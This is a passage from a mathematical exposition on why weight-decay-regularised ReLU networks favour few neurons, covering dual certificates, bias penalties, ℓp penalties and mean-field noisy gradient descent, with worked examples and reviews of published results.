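Take the data (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The straight lines between neighbouring points have slopes 0, 1 and 2. At least three functions fit the data with a total change of slope of 2:

- One kink: 2·max(0, x − 1.5).
- Two kinks: max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).
- A curve: zero up to x = 1, then (x − 1)² up to x = 2, then the line 2x − 3.

| Function | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
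|---|---|---|
| One kink | 2 | 3.606 |
| Two kinks | 2 | 3.650 |
| Curve | 2 | 3.620 |

If the biases are not penalised, all three have the same penalty, even though the curve needs infinitely many neurons. If the biases are penalised, the single kink has the smallest penalty, by the merging argument. The vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) of the two neurons add up to (2, −3), whose length √13 is less than √2 + √5.

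A dual certificate proves that no other function does better. With a free linear term, its weights pⱼ must satisfy Σ pⱼ = 0 and Σ pⱼ·xⱼ = 0, because otherwise the free line could still improve the fit. Let

h(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ·max(0, xⱼ − t).

The certificate requires |h(t)| to be at most the penalty for a kink of size one at t. This penalty is 1 if the biases are free and √(1 + t²) if they are penalised. An optimal function can have kinks only where |h(t)| equals this penalty.

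For free biases, p = (1, −1, −1, 1) makes h rise from 0 to 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, stay at 1 until t = 2 and fall back to 0 at t = 3. So h equals the bound on the whole interval from 1 to 2, and Σ pⱼ·yⱼ = 2 confirms the optimal cost. Any way of spreading a slope increase of 2 over this interval, with an average position of 1.5, gives an optimal function.

For penalised biases, take p = (2.5, −1, −5.5, 4)/√3.25. Between 1 and 2 this gives

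h(t) = (1 + 1.5·t)/√3.25,

which is the tangent to √(1 + t²) at t = 1.5. The curve lies strictly above its tangent everywhere else, and h also stays below the bound outside the interval. An optimal function can therefore have a kink only at 1.5, so the single kink is the unique optimum. Its cost is Σ pⱼ·yⱼ = 3.606.

The preference for one kink comes from the curvature of √(1 + t²), which is (1 + t²)^(−3/2). At t = 1.5 the curvature is 0.17, and the penalty for two kinks is 1.2% higher than for one. If we shift all four inputs by 100, the curvature at the kink drops to about one millionth. The penalty for one kink is then 203.01, and for two kinks it is only 2.4·10⁻⁷ higher, about one part in a billion. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, too few to represent this difference. The optimum is still unique, but practically nothing would steer training towards it, so centring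 the inputs around zero matters for sparsity.

### All the optimal functions when biases are free

Savarese and colleagues prove that when biases are not penalised, joining the data points with straight lines is always optimal if the slopes beyond the first and last points are chosen well. They also trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on ten points with λ = 10⁻⁵. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions. In one region, the slope of a trained network's function changed gradually, whereas the slope of the straight-line solution changes abruptly.

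*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) describes every optimal function for the case with a free linear term. At each interior data point, the straight-line solution bends up, bends down or stays straight. An optimal function can differ from the straight-line solution only between two neighbouring points where that solution bends the same way. There it must stay inside the triangle formed by the segment joining the points and the extensions of the two adjacent segments. In the four-point example, the triangle has corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1), and an optimal function may follow any convex path through it. The optimum is therefore unique exactly when no two neighbouring points bend the same way, and otherwise there are infinitely many.

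The bends also determine the fewest kinks an optimal function can have. A run of k consecutive points that bend the same way needs k/2 kinks, rounded up. If k is odd and at least three, infinitely many functions reach this minimum. Debarre and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one of the sparsest optimal functions in at most two passes through the data. The same results hold when λ > 0, because all optimal functions make the same predictions on the data, and these predictions can replace the labels.

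So when the inputs lie on a line, a sparse optimum always exists and is easy to find. But a training method that only minimises the loss does not favour it over the other optima.

### When penalised biases give the fewest kinks

Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with penalised biases and an unpenalised linear term, exactly one function fits any given data with the smallest penalty, and it has at most n − 1 kinks. They also prove that it has the fewest kinks of any function that fits the data, provided there are no six consecutive points on which the straight-line solution keeps bending up or keeps bending down. Labels from a function with a few straight pieces usually satisfy this condition, but labels from a parabola at six or more points do not.

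Six points are enough for a counterexample. Put the inputs at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with labels 3, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The sparsest fit has kinks at −1 and 1, each with a slope change of 2, and costs 4√2 ≈ 5.657. Another fit has three kinks:

| Position of the kink | Change of slope | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −4/3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4/3 | 1.2 | 2 |

The total is 5.6, so the optimum uses three neurons although two would be enough. A certificate with p = (1.8, −2.6, 0.8, 0.8, −2.6, 1.8) confirms this, since its h reaches the bound only at these three positions.

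For runs of exactly four points, Boursier and Flammarion give an exact criterion, which has a simple form in terms of angles. Let x₃ and x₄ be the two middle points of the six, and let t₁ and t₂ be the kinks of the sparsest fit. The sparsest fit is optimal if and only if

arctan x₄ − arctan x₃ ≤ (arctan x₃ − arctan t₁) + (arctan t₂ − arctan x₄).

In the example, the left side is 0.93 and the right side is 0.64, so the criterion fails. If we move all six points 2.5 to the right, the two sides become 0.14 and 0.17, and the two-kink fit becomes optimal. The position of the data therefore affects both the number of neurons and the strength of the preference.

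Longer convex runs are worse for sparsity. Boursier and Flammarion found that, on random data with 35 points in one convex run, the optimum was rarely among the sparsest fits, which need 17 kinks. It seemed able to have close to 34. The optimum is still unique and has finitely many kinks, as the theorems guarantee.

### Trained networks and classification

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 200 neurons with λ = 0.001, with and without the biases in the penalty. When the biases were penalised, the final function had two kinks, the fewest that can fit the data. When they were not, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth near x = −0.5 and had an extra kink at x = 0. These networks had no free linear term, but adding one gave similar results. Both versions became sparse when the starting weights were small. They attribute this to gradient descent, which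 treats biases like other weights and so can favour small biases even when they are not penalised.

Classification is simpler than regression in this respect. The labels are then 1 or −1, and the network only has to satisfy yⱼ·f(xⱼ) ≥ 1. Drabik and colleagues solve this case completely on a line, under a mild condition on where the data lie relative to zero. Suppose the label switches r times as x increases, with r at least three. With free biases, the optimal functions are those that meet two conditions:

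- They equal the labels exactly at the two points on either side of each switch.
- They have kinks only within the stretches of equal labels between two switches, and these kinks bend towards zero, which is downwards where the label is 1.

With penalised biases, the optimal function is unique and has exactly one kink per stretch. It therefore has r − 1 kinks, the fewest possible, for runs of any length. Merging two kinks within a stretch pushes the function further to the correct side, so it never violates a constraint. In regression, the same merge can move the function off a data point.

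Drabik and colleagues also found that a weak penalty rules out more solutions than exact minimisation of the norm. They studied the logistic loss, which keeps falling as points move further to the correct side. If λ is small enough, all kinks in a stretch must lie between the same two neighbouring inputs, even with free biases. If two kinks had a data point between them, moving the function there towards the correct side would lower the loss without increasing the penalty. With dense data, the kinks must therefore lie in a small interval, although they need not merge.

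The free linear term does not change the optimal functions in this setting, but it makes them easier to find. Take the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The optimal cost with free biases is 6, because the slope increases by 3 once and decreases by 3 once. Without the free linear term, some parameter settings with costs of 7 and 11 also satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum. With it, every parameter setting that satisfies those conditions is a global optimum. In experiments with 60 random seeds per setting, training with the free term reached or came close to the global minimum of the regularised loss whenever it classified all points correctly. Without it, the best runs did too, but the average loss was usually well above the minimum.

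### More than one input

With d > 1 inputs, a neuron's kink lies along a hyperplane, so f″ no longer describes where the kinks are. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) uses the Radon transform to calculate the smallest weight penalty needed to represent f when biases are not penalised. The Radon transform gives a function's integral over every hyperplane. The calculation applies the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives) raised to the power (d + 1)/2 to f, takes the Radon transform, and integrates its absolute value. For d = 1, the power is one and a hyperplane is a single point, so the main term is again ∫|f″(x)| dx. The penalty is finite for functions with integrable derivatives of order above d + 1, so this guarantee requires smoother functions as d grows.

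Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* that fitting data with this kind of penalty always has a solution that is a network of finite width. Liang and colleagues summarise such results for free biases as showing that some optimal network has a width below a bound that depends on the data. With penalised biases, the bound holds for every optimal network. This difference exists in any dimension. If we place the four points of the earlier example along a line in the plane, the curve is still an optimal function when biases are free, and it still needs infinitely many neurons.

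### Penalties that grow more slowly than the weight

Both penalties above are proportional to the change of slope, so without the factor √(1 + t²) splitting a kink doesn't change the penalty. If we replace |c| by |c|ᵖ with p between 0 and 1, splitting increases it. For p = ½ in the four-point example, one kink of size 2 has a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, and two kinks of size 1 have a penalty of 2. Approximating the curve by k equal kinks gives a penalty of √(2k), which grows without limit as k increases.

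Nakhleh and Nowak study this penalty in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*. For inputs on a line, with free biases and a free linear term, they prove that every optimal function has at most n − 2 kinks. It also has the smallest possible total change of slope, so it is among the functions that are optimal for p = 1. For all but finitely many p, the optimum is unique apart from ties between functions whose kinks have the same sizes. When p is below some threshold p* that depends on the data, the optimum has the fewest kinks possible.

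The proof uses the triangles from the section on free biases. Inside them, the possible slopes of an optimal function form a box, and the penalty is strictly concave on this box. A strictly concave function on a box reaches its minimum only at corners, and a box has finitely many. As p goes to zero, |c|ᵖ goes to one for every kink, so the penalty approaches the number of kinks, and for small enough p the minimum is at a corner with the fewest kinks.

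Six equally spaced points show why p may have to be small. Suppose the slope changes by 1, 10, 10 and 1 at the four interior points. Merging them in pairs gives two kinks of size 11, with a penalty of 2·11ᵖ. Merging only the middle two gives kinks of sizes 1, 20 and 1, with a penalty of 2 + 20ᵖ. At p = ½ the penalties are 6.63 and 6.47, so the fit with three kinks has the lower penalty. The fit with two kinks has the lower penalty only when p is below about 0.44. If no more than two consecutive points bend the same way, every p below one gives a sparsest fit. In general, Nakhleh and Nowak know of no efficient way to compute the threshold.

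With several inputs, the penalty applies the power p to each entry of the vector a·(w, b), so it includes biases too. There is again a threshold p*, but below it the optimum has the fewest non-zero input weights and biases, which need not mean the fewest neurons. For any p below one, the optimum has at most n neurons.

These results all concern global optima of a nonconvex problem, which training may not reach. In small experiments on synthetic data, Nakhleh and Nowak compared penalties with p = 0.4, 0.7 and 1 against ordinary weight decay and no penalty. All three gave much sparser networks, much earlier in training, than either alternative, and p = 0.4 gave the sparsest. On the data with one input variable, p = 0.4 found the sparsest possible network.

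### When the data set grows without limit

Both earlier bounds on the number of neurons grow with the size of the data set, so neither is finite with unlimited data. Penalising the biases does not change this.

A solvable example is the target y = x²/2 with inputs spread evenly over the whole interval from −1 to 1. The sum over data points in the loss becomes an average over the interval. With free biases and a free linear term, the certificate then satisfies

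h″(t) = (y(t) − f(t))/(2λ).

Wherever the neurons are spread over an interval, h must equal 1, so h″ = 0 and f = y. For λ = 10⁻⁴, the optimal function equals x²/2 between about −0.65 and 0.65, has a kink of size 0.12 at each end, and is straight beyond. All optimal networks make the same predictions on the data, which now include every x in the data interval, so they all share this curved middle part and need infinitely many neurons. With penalised biases, h must equal √(1 + t²) instead, and the middle part becomes x²/2 − 2λ·(1 + x²)^(−3/2), which is also curved and therefore also needs infinitely many neurons.

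Pieper and Petrosyan (2020) found the same effect in experiments, which they report in *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks*. With many data points, the ordinary penalty left clusters of neurons with nearly equal directions and very small output weights. They replaced the output weight |a| of each unit-length neuron in the penalty with φ(|a|), where φ is a function that starts with slope one and flattens as |a| grows. One example is

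φ(z) = log(1 + γz)/γ,

which approaches the ordinary penalty as γ goes to zero. They prove that every local minimum then has finitely many neurons, even with unlimited data. With n data points, every local minimum has at most n neurons, whereas the ordinary penalty guarantees this only for some optimal network.

Neurons with small output weights of the same sign can no longer be arbitrarily close together. If an amount ε of output weight moves from one such neuron to another, the penalty falls, to second order, by at least λκε², where κ is the rate at which the slope of φ falls near zero. If the neurons' directions differ by a distance θ, the second-order rise in the error is at most ½ε²θ² times the average of |x̃|². The first-order change cannot prevent a decrease, because ε can have either sign. So if θ² times the average of |x̃|² is below 2λκ, the network is not at a local minimum. Small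 neurons of equal sign must therefore be at least a fixed distance apart, whatever the number of data points, and only finitely many fit on the sphere. With the ordinary penalty κ is zero, so there is no minimum distance. The entropy penalty that noise adds to gradient descent even favours spreading the neurons out.

Pieper and Petrosyan tested the method on 1,000 points from a function of one variable, with λ = 10⁻⁵. They used an equal mix of the ordinary penalty and a logarithmic one, and raised γ in steps:

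| γ | Neurons | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 130 | 0.00446 |
| 0.001 | 71 | 0.00445 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 0.00431 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.00384 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.00351 |

The error fell slightly even though the network lost most of its neurons. A second experiment fitted the distance from a fixed point in the plane, |x − x̂|, on a grid of 441 points. An exact representation of this function spreads its weight over neurons in a whole circle of directions, all with kinks passing through x̂. With γ = 0.001, the network had 75 neurons that filled the circle densely. With γ = 3.12, it had 18 neurons spaced almost evenly around the circle, but the error more than tripled, from 0.00019 to 0.00064.

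With the new penalty, the average squared distance between the network and the true function at every local minimum is still at most 2λ times the function's variation norm, plus the average squared error in the labels. Nakhleh and Nowak's |c|ᵖ penalty has no such guarantee at local minima, because its slope at zero is infinite. Adding a neuron with a tiny weight therefore always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the fitting error, so the empty network is a local minimum.

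The drawback is that the problem is no longer convex in the measure. Pieper and Petrosyan point out that finding a global minimum is NP-hard for a problem of similar structure, so they look for local minima. Their algorithm starts from any network and uses the dual certificate to find directions in which a new neuron would lower the loss. It adds neurons in those directions, trains the weights, deletes every neuron whose output weight has reached zero, and repeats. The search for new directions starts from random points and can miss some, especially when there are many inputs.

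## Does noisy gradient descent reach a sparse solution?

The optimal networks of the last three sections have few neurons, but training moves all neurons a little at each step instead of solving a convex program, so it could end at a network that is not optimal. For infinitely wide networks, researchers have proved that gradient descent with random noise approaches a network with finitely many kinks as the noise goes to zero. Their proofs take several limits in a fixed order and do not show how long training takes.

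### A moving cloud of neurons

Write θ = (a, w, b) for the weights of one neuron. In a wide network, a neuron affects the others only through the output f, to which it contributes a share of 1/m. All neurons therefore move in the same landscape, whose height at θ is

Ψ(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)·a·max(0, w·xⱼ + b) + (λ/2)(a² + |w|² + b²).

Up to a factor of 1/m, this is how much the loss changes if we add one neuron with weights θ. If we scale up the step size to cancel the factor 1/m, gradient descent moves each neuron with velocity −∇Ψ(θ). As the neurons move, f changes, and so does Ψ.

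As m goes to infinity, the neurons become a density ρ(θ) that changes over time t according to

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ).

This equation describes a fluid whose particles at θ have velocity −∇Ψ(θ). It describes steepest descent on the loss if we measure the distance between two distributions by how far neurons must travel to turn one into the other. This distance is the Wasserstein distance, and the descent is a Wasserstein gradient flow.

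Chizat and Bach prove that the flow can only converge to a global minimum. The proof relies on the fact that rescaling a neuron's weights rescales its effect. Take a neuron with direction u and a = |(w, b)|, and let η(u) be the certificate function computed from the network's current errors. On this neuron's ray,

Ψ = (λ/2)·|θ|²·(1 − η(u)),

so the size |θ| grows at the rate λ(η(u) − 1). If the flow stopped at a distribution that was not optimal, |η| would exceed one in some direction. Even a tiny neuron with that direction and the matching output sign would then grow exponentially, so the flow could not have stopped. The argument works only if there is always a neuron in that direction.

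The theorem has four conditions:

- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by c > 0 multiplies its output and its penalty by c².
- The starting neurons surround the origin, so that any continuous path from a small sphere to a larger one passes through one of them. The flow moves neurons continuously and cannot tear a hole in this surface. No finite network meets the condition.
- A technical regularity condition holds, which excludes artificial cases.
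- The distribution of the neurons converges. Chizat and Bach assume this because they could not rule out a flow that never settles.

Chizat and Bach point out that they cannot define the flow for ordinary weights because the kink of the ReLU makes the gradient discontinuous. For the ReLU they therefore fix each neuron's output sign and write each input weight as s·|s| with a trainable number s. The usual penalty on the squares s² then becomes a penalty on |w₁| + … + |w_d| + |b| instead of the length of (w, b). The neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total penalty of 2, and so does their sum (1, 1), so merging them does not lower the penalty. The flow's limit is a global minimum, but it may therefore have several neurons in one cell.

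The theorem also doesn't give a convergence rate or the number of neurons needed. In an experiment with ordinary ReLU weights, Chizat and Bach fitted data generated by a network of four neurons. Training failed with five neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

### Adding noise

Suppose that each step of size s also adds a random vector g of independent Gaussian numbers:

θ ← θ − s·∇Ψ(θ) + √(2s/β)·g.

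The number 1/β is called the temperature. The equation for the density gains the term (1/β)Δρ, which spreads neurons out as heat spreads in a metal. The 2018 mean-field paper of Mei and colleagues shows that the flow then descends the free energy

F(ρ) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/2)∫|θ|²ρ dθ − (1/β)·H(ρ),

where H(ρ) = −∫ρ log ρ dθ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out densities. The first two terms are the loss. They are convex in ρ, and the entropy term makes the sum strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser. Mei and colleagues prove that the flow converges to it from almost any starting density. The starting neurons no longer have to surround the origin, because noise puts some neurons in every direction. Their proof requires λ > 0 and neurons whose output is a bounded, smooth function of the weights.

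The form of the minimiser follows from a short argument. At the minimum, moving a small amount of mass from one θ to another can't change F to first order, so Ψ(θ) + (1/β)·log ρ(θ) must be the same for all θ. This gives

ρ(θ) = exp(−β·Ψ(θ))/Z,

where the constant Z makes the total mass one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. The equation defines ρ only implicitly, since Ψ depends on the output f, which depends on ρ.

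At any positive temperature, the density is positive everywhere, so no two neurons have exactly the same direction and the effective width is the full width m. A distribution with atoms has an entropy of −∞ and therefore infinite free energy. Sparsity can only appear as the temperature goes to zero.

Training on one random data point at a time also makes gradient descent noisy, but this noise averages out as the width grows and the steps shrink. The theorems are about the Gaussian noise that the experimenter adds.

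### Why the neurons gather on a few rays

Inside one cell, a neuron's outputs on the data are linear in v = (w, b). Let pⱼ = (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))/(nλ) be the same numbers as in the dual certificate, and let z be the sum of pⱼ·x̃ⱼ over the cell's active data points. Then

Ψ = λ·(½a² − a·(z·v) + ½|v|²).

For a fixed v, the lowest point is at a = z·v, and the height there is

(λ/2)·(|v|² − (z·v)²).

Write v = r·u, where r is the length and u the direction. Since z·u = η(u), the Boltzmann density of v is proportional to

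exp(−(βλ/2)·r²·(1 − η(u)²)).

If |η(u)| is below one, this is a bell curve in r with width 1/√(βλ(1 − η(u)²)), so for a fixed η(u), the neurons with direction u shrink to zero as the temperature falls. If |η(u)| is above one, the density would grow without limit as r increases, so it could not be normalized. Neurons can therefore keep a substantial size at low temperature only where |η| is close to one. In the limit, this becomes the condition that the dual certificate has absolute value one.

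We can also see this from the expression |v|² − (z·v)², which equals |v|² when v is perpendicular to z and (1 − |z|²)·|v|² when v is parallel to z. The vectors for which it is zero or negative form a cone around the line spanned by z if |z| > 1, only that line if |z| = 1, and only the origin if |z| < 1. As the temperature falls, the part of this region inside the cell shrinks to a single ray. It is also possible for z to point outside the cell with |z| > 1, and then the cone can touch the cell only at its boundary in the limit.

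A single data point gives a case that we can solve completely. Let x = 0 with label 1 and λ = 0.1. Without noise, the optimal output at x = 0 is 0.9, and the only direction in use is (w, b) = (0, 1), a constant neuron. With noise, solving the Boltzmann equation gives these values for an infinitely wide network:

| Temperature 1/β | Output at x = 0 | Neurons active at x = 0 | Median angle between active neurons and (0, 1) |
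|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.9042 | 78% | 16° |
| 10⁻³ | 0.9005 | 91% | 5.7° |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9000 | 99.0% | 0.60° |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.9000 | 99.9% | 0.06° |

The output is almost exact long before the neurons line up. At low temperatures, a hundredfold reduction in temperature makes the angles about ten times smaller. The active neurons end up with different sizes. Their biases follow half of a bell curve with a width of about one, while their input weights have a typical size of only 1/√(βλ). This is why the theorems are about the neurons' directions rather than their full weights.

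### At most three kinks between neighbouring inputs

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, proved the first theorem of this kind, for inputs on a line. They study the second derivative of the learned function at a point x, which depends only on the neurons with their kink at x. Such a neuron has b = −w·x, and if it is active to the right, the expression above becomes

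w²·(1 + x² − h(x)²),

where h is the certificate function from the previous section, here without the free line. Wherever the bracket is positive, the second derivative goes to zero as the temperature does, at a rate of order 1/(βλ^(7/4)). The function therefore becomes straight there, and kinks can only survive where |h(x)| reaches √(1 + x²), the penalty for a kink of size one at x.

On the interval between two neighbouring inputs, h is a straight line, so the bracket is a quadratic function of x. In the limit, it cannot be negative anywhere on the interval. If the quadratic curves upwards, it can touch zero at only one point. If it curves downwards, it can be zero only at the two ends. Neurons that are active to the left give a second quadratic with the same two options. So each interval has at most three kinks, counting its ends, and it has three only if there is one at each end and one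 in between.

The learned function can have more kinks than it needs to fit the data. In one simulation by Shevchenko and colleagues, a 1,000-neuron network trained without noise or weight decay had two kinks where one would have been enough.

### At most 2P − 1 directions

Liang and colleagues extended the result to inputs of any dimension and from the function to the neurons. Let P now be the number of ways a hyperplane can split the data points into two groups, which is half the number of cells. As the temperature goes to zero, the vectors (w, b) of all neurons end up on at most 2P − 1 rays from the origin. The neurons on each ray act as one effective neuron, whose output weight is the average of a·|(w, b)| over the whole network, with neurons off the ray counted as zero.

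This is the bound from the earlier section on cells, where it was 73 for nine points in the plane. For n points on a line, P is n, so ten points allow at most 19 directions. The bound is the same for every positive λ. Weight decay still affects the slopes. In experiments with several values of λ, the resulting functions were all piecewise linear, and stronger weight decay made them flatter.

A second theorem limits how similar the remaining neurons can be. Liang and colleagues prove three things about their three-valued activation patterns, which also record the data points that lie exactly on a neuron's kink:

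- All patterns are different, and none can turn into another by moving some of its points onto the kink.
- Every neuron is active on at least one data point.
- At most two neurons belong to the same closed cell, and if there are two, both have a kink that passes through a data point.

The function f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), the optimal fit to four labels at −1, 0, 1 and 2 in an earlier section, is an example of what this allows. Both neurons have their kinks at data points and belong to the closed cell of neurons that are active at 1 and 2 and inactive at −1 and 0. Adding a neuron that is active to the right of 0.5 would break the first rule, because moving the data point 0 or 1 onto its kink would give the pattern of an existing neuron.

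These rules match the ones that the dual certificate gives for optimal networks because in the limit, as at an optimum, |η| is at most one everywhere and neurons remain only where it equals one. So if the sizes of the neurons converge as well as their directions, the limiting network satisfies the conditions for a global minimum of the loss with weight decay.

### Where the kinks are for two data points

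Finding the exact kink positions requires knowing the remaining errors pⱼ, which are hard to find for general data. Liang and colleagues work them out for two opposite points x₁ and −x₁ whose labels have the same size.

If the labels are equal, the two errors are also equal by symmetry. When |x₁| < 1, the learned function has no kinks. When |x₁| ≥ 1, it can have kinks only on the hyperplanes x₁·x = 1 and x₁·x = −1. The theorem does not determine whether these kinks occur, but for inputs on a line, the earlier comparison with the constant neuron shows that they appear only when |x₁| is at least √3.

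If the labels are opposite, the possible kinks are x₁·x = c and x₁·x = −c, where c is the smaller of 1 and |x₁|². The kinks pass through the data points when |x₁| ≤ 1 and lie between the data points when |x₁| > 1.

Shevchenko and colleagues had already studied the points −10 and 10, both with label 2. Any function that is straight between the two points has a loss of at least 1.5λ for λ ≤ 1. The V-shaped function |x|/5 has a loss of 0.4λ, so the learned function must have a kink between the points. According to the formula of Liang and colleagues, the optimal function has two kinks, at −0.1 and 0.1, with a short flat piece between them instead of a sharp corner. A fit with this shape has a penalty of about 0.398λ. In a simulation with 500 neurons, without noise or weight decay, the trained function was close to the V.

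Such kinks inside the interval are never needed when training with free biases, because joining neighbouring data points by straight lines is then always optimal.

### The experiment with 1,000 neurons

The main experiment by Liang and colleagues used a network with 1,000 neurons and nine data points in the plane. They drew all starting weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001, and used a step size of 0.001 and λ = 0.01. They ran two million steps, each on one randomly chosen data point, without added noise.

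After training, the neurons fell into two groups. Some were almost exactly at the origin and contributed nothing. The others formed narrow clusters of directions, found by the clustering method described earlier. The widest cluster measured 7.9·10⁻⁴ radians, or about 0.045°. Liang and colleagues describe the number of clusters only as small. The learned function was piecewise linear and fitted the data approximately, as expected with weight decay. Its kinks followed the three rules above.

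A companion experiment used two data points on a line, the same network and one million steps. The kinks matched the locations given by the two-point theorem. Liang and colleagues also trained on one data set at several temperatures. The learned function was smooth when the noise was strong and approached a piecewise linear function as they reduced the noise.

These results agree with the theorems, but the main run is a weak test of them because it had no noise. As an earlier section showed, neurons inside one cell share a direction wherever noise-free gradient descent comes to rest, even if the network is not optimal. The run probably came close to a resting point, since it was long enough for weight decay to remove idle neurons. The alignment inside cells therefore does not show that training reached the optimum. Nor does the first rule about patterns, which also holds at non-optimal resting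 points. For example, a non-zero neuron can rest inside a cell only if |z| = 1, and then |η| is below one everywhere else in the closed cell, so no neuron can rest on the cell's boundary. To test directly whether a resting point is optimal, one checks whether |η| is at most one in every direction.

The starting weights were also tiny, which on its own can make neurons align early in training. A run from large starting weights with a slowly falling temperature would be closer to the setting of the proof.

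### The order of the limits

The theorems describe what happens after five limits:

1. The width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, at a fixed training time.
2. The training time goes to infinity.
3. A smoothed version of the ReLU approaches one with a sharp kink.
4. A cap on the neuron's output goes to infinity.
5. The temperature goes to zero.

The last two limits are taken together, and Shevchenko and colleagues note that some of the others cannot be reordered. Reversing the first two, for example, would mean training a finite network forever before making it wider. The theorems do not cover a network of fixed width that trains at zero temperature from the start, as in the experiment.

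The smoothing and the cap are needed because the convergence theorem of Mei and colleagues requires bounded, smooth neurons. If the cap limits the output weight at level T, the ReLU itself levels off at values between T² and 2T². With a cap, the Boltzmann density exists even where |η| is slightly above one, and Shevchenko and colleagues show that the kinks with |h(x)| ≥ √(1 + x²) occupy a total length of at most about e^(Cβ)/T², where C is a constant. For this length to vanish, T must grow exponentially in β. Such a high cap has no effect in practice, but the proof still covers a sequence of capped networks, not any single ReLU network. Liang and colleagues write that nobody has yet proved end-to-end convergence for mean-field training of the ReLU itself.

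If the weight decay λ is zero and the neurons are bounded, exp(−βΨ) does not decay for large weights, so its total mass is infinite and there is no Boltzmann distribution. Liang and colleagues also need λ to stay positive in the limit to show that neurons off the rays disappear. Shevchenko and colleagues, who study only the function the network computes, allow λ to go to zero as long as βλ^(7/4) goes to infinity. For example, λ = 1/√β meets both conditions.

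Finally, the theorems assume that the networks converge as the temperature falls. This is a mild assumption for the learned function, because Liang and colleagues prove that every sequence of temperatures going to zero has a subsequence along which the function converges. Every possible limit is therefore piecewise linear. But different subsequences could have different limits, because the loss without entropy can have several minimisers. The simulations by Shevchenko and colleagues suggest there is only one limit.

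The theorem on directions also assumes that the average squared size of the neurons converges along with their distribution, but Liang and colleagues could prove only that the distribution converges. Without the extra assumption, a vanishing fraction of neurons with ever larger weights could contribute part of the output. For example, one neuron in a million with a and |(w, b)| both equal to 1,000 would contribute about as much as the other 999,999 together if their values were all one.

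### How long training takes

Neither theorem contains a training time, and the known bounds are pessimistic in two ways.

The gap between a finite network and the infinite one can grow with time. Shevchenko and colleagues quote a bound from earlier mean-field work in which the error of a network of width m after time t is of order e^(Ct)/√m for small steps, up to logarithms. To keep this bound fixed, the width must grow like e^(2Ct). With C = 1, the required width would grow about sevenfold per unit of time. The run with 1,000 neurons lasted about 4,000 units of time, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it. In their simulations, the networks approached the limiting behaviour quickly, which suggests that the bound is loose.

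Noisy gradient descent can also take a long time to reach the Boltzmann distribution. A particle that needs noise to cross a barrier of height B generally takes a time of order e^(βB). For B = 0.01, this is about 22,000 at β = 1,000 and about 10⁴³ at β = 10,000. Convergence proofs usually express the speed in terms of the log-Sobolev constant, which is small when the noise takes a long time to spread particles over the whole distribution. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reviews such results for noisy gradient descent, which is also called Langevin dynamics. In an analysis by Raginsky and colleagues, the convergence rate worsens exponentially with β. For infinitely wide networks, results with explicit rates commonly assume that the log-Sobolev constant stays above a positive number throughout training.

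An uncapped ReLU does not satisfy this assumption. In the one-point example, an untrained network outputs about zero, so p = (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10 and |η| is up to 10. The function exp(−βΨ) then has infinite mass, so it has no log-Sobolev constant. With a cap, it can be normalized to a density, but almost all of the mass is at weights near the cap.

The end of training looks better, because |η| is below one in every direction of the final landscape. Ψ is therefore positive everywhere except at the origin and decreases steadily along every ray towards it, so any neuron can move down to the origin and leave in another direction without crossing a barrier. In the one-point example, an active neuron's size loses its dependence on its starting value after about 2,000 units of time at a temperature of 10⁻³ and after about 180,000 at 10⁻⁵. This is slow, but the time grows in proportion to β rather than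 exponentially.

Recent work supports the idea that the last phase is faster than the general bounds guarantee. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) proves a rate for distributions that start close to the stationary one. The rate depends on the Poincaré constant, which is never smaller than the log-Sobolev constant. At low temperature, the ratio between the two is typically about β, so at a temperature of 10⁻³ the guaranteed rate is about a thousand times higher. But the result does not cover the earlier phase, when neurons must find the right cells. In addition, one of the conditions that the paper discusses holds for shallow networks only if the neurons are bounded, which again excludes the plain ReLU.

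Lowering the temperature slowly during training would avoid the separate limits. Shevchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Chizat that such a schedule converges to the minimisers of the noiseless loss, under conditions on the landscape. For the ReLU with weight decay, a proof of this kind would show directly that training reaches the sparse optimum.

### When the number of inputs grows with the width

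The theorems so far keep the data fixed while the width grows. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, let the width, the number of data points and the input dimension grow together. They study the distribution that noisy gradient descent with weight decay would eventually reach, at a temperature close to zero. The bound of 2P − 1 directions is useless in this setting, because all activation patterns are usually possible when there are at least as many input dimensions as data points. For 500 points, the bound would be about 10¹⁵⁰ directions.

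The networks were nevertheless very sparse. One network of 500 ReLU neurons learned to sort 500 mutually orthogonal inputs into three randomly assigned classes. Three neurons, one for each class, did all the classifying, and their weights were larger than the others' by a factor of order √m. The other 497 neurons shared the same output weights and responded to the inputs almost regardless of class. A network of 100 neurons that learned to distinguish the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 from 100 images also had three such neurons. In a network with two hidden layers, three neurons in each layer stood out.

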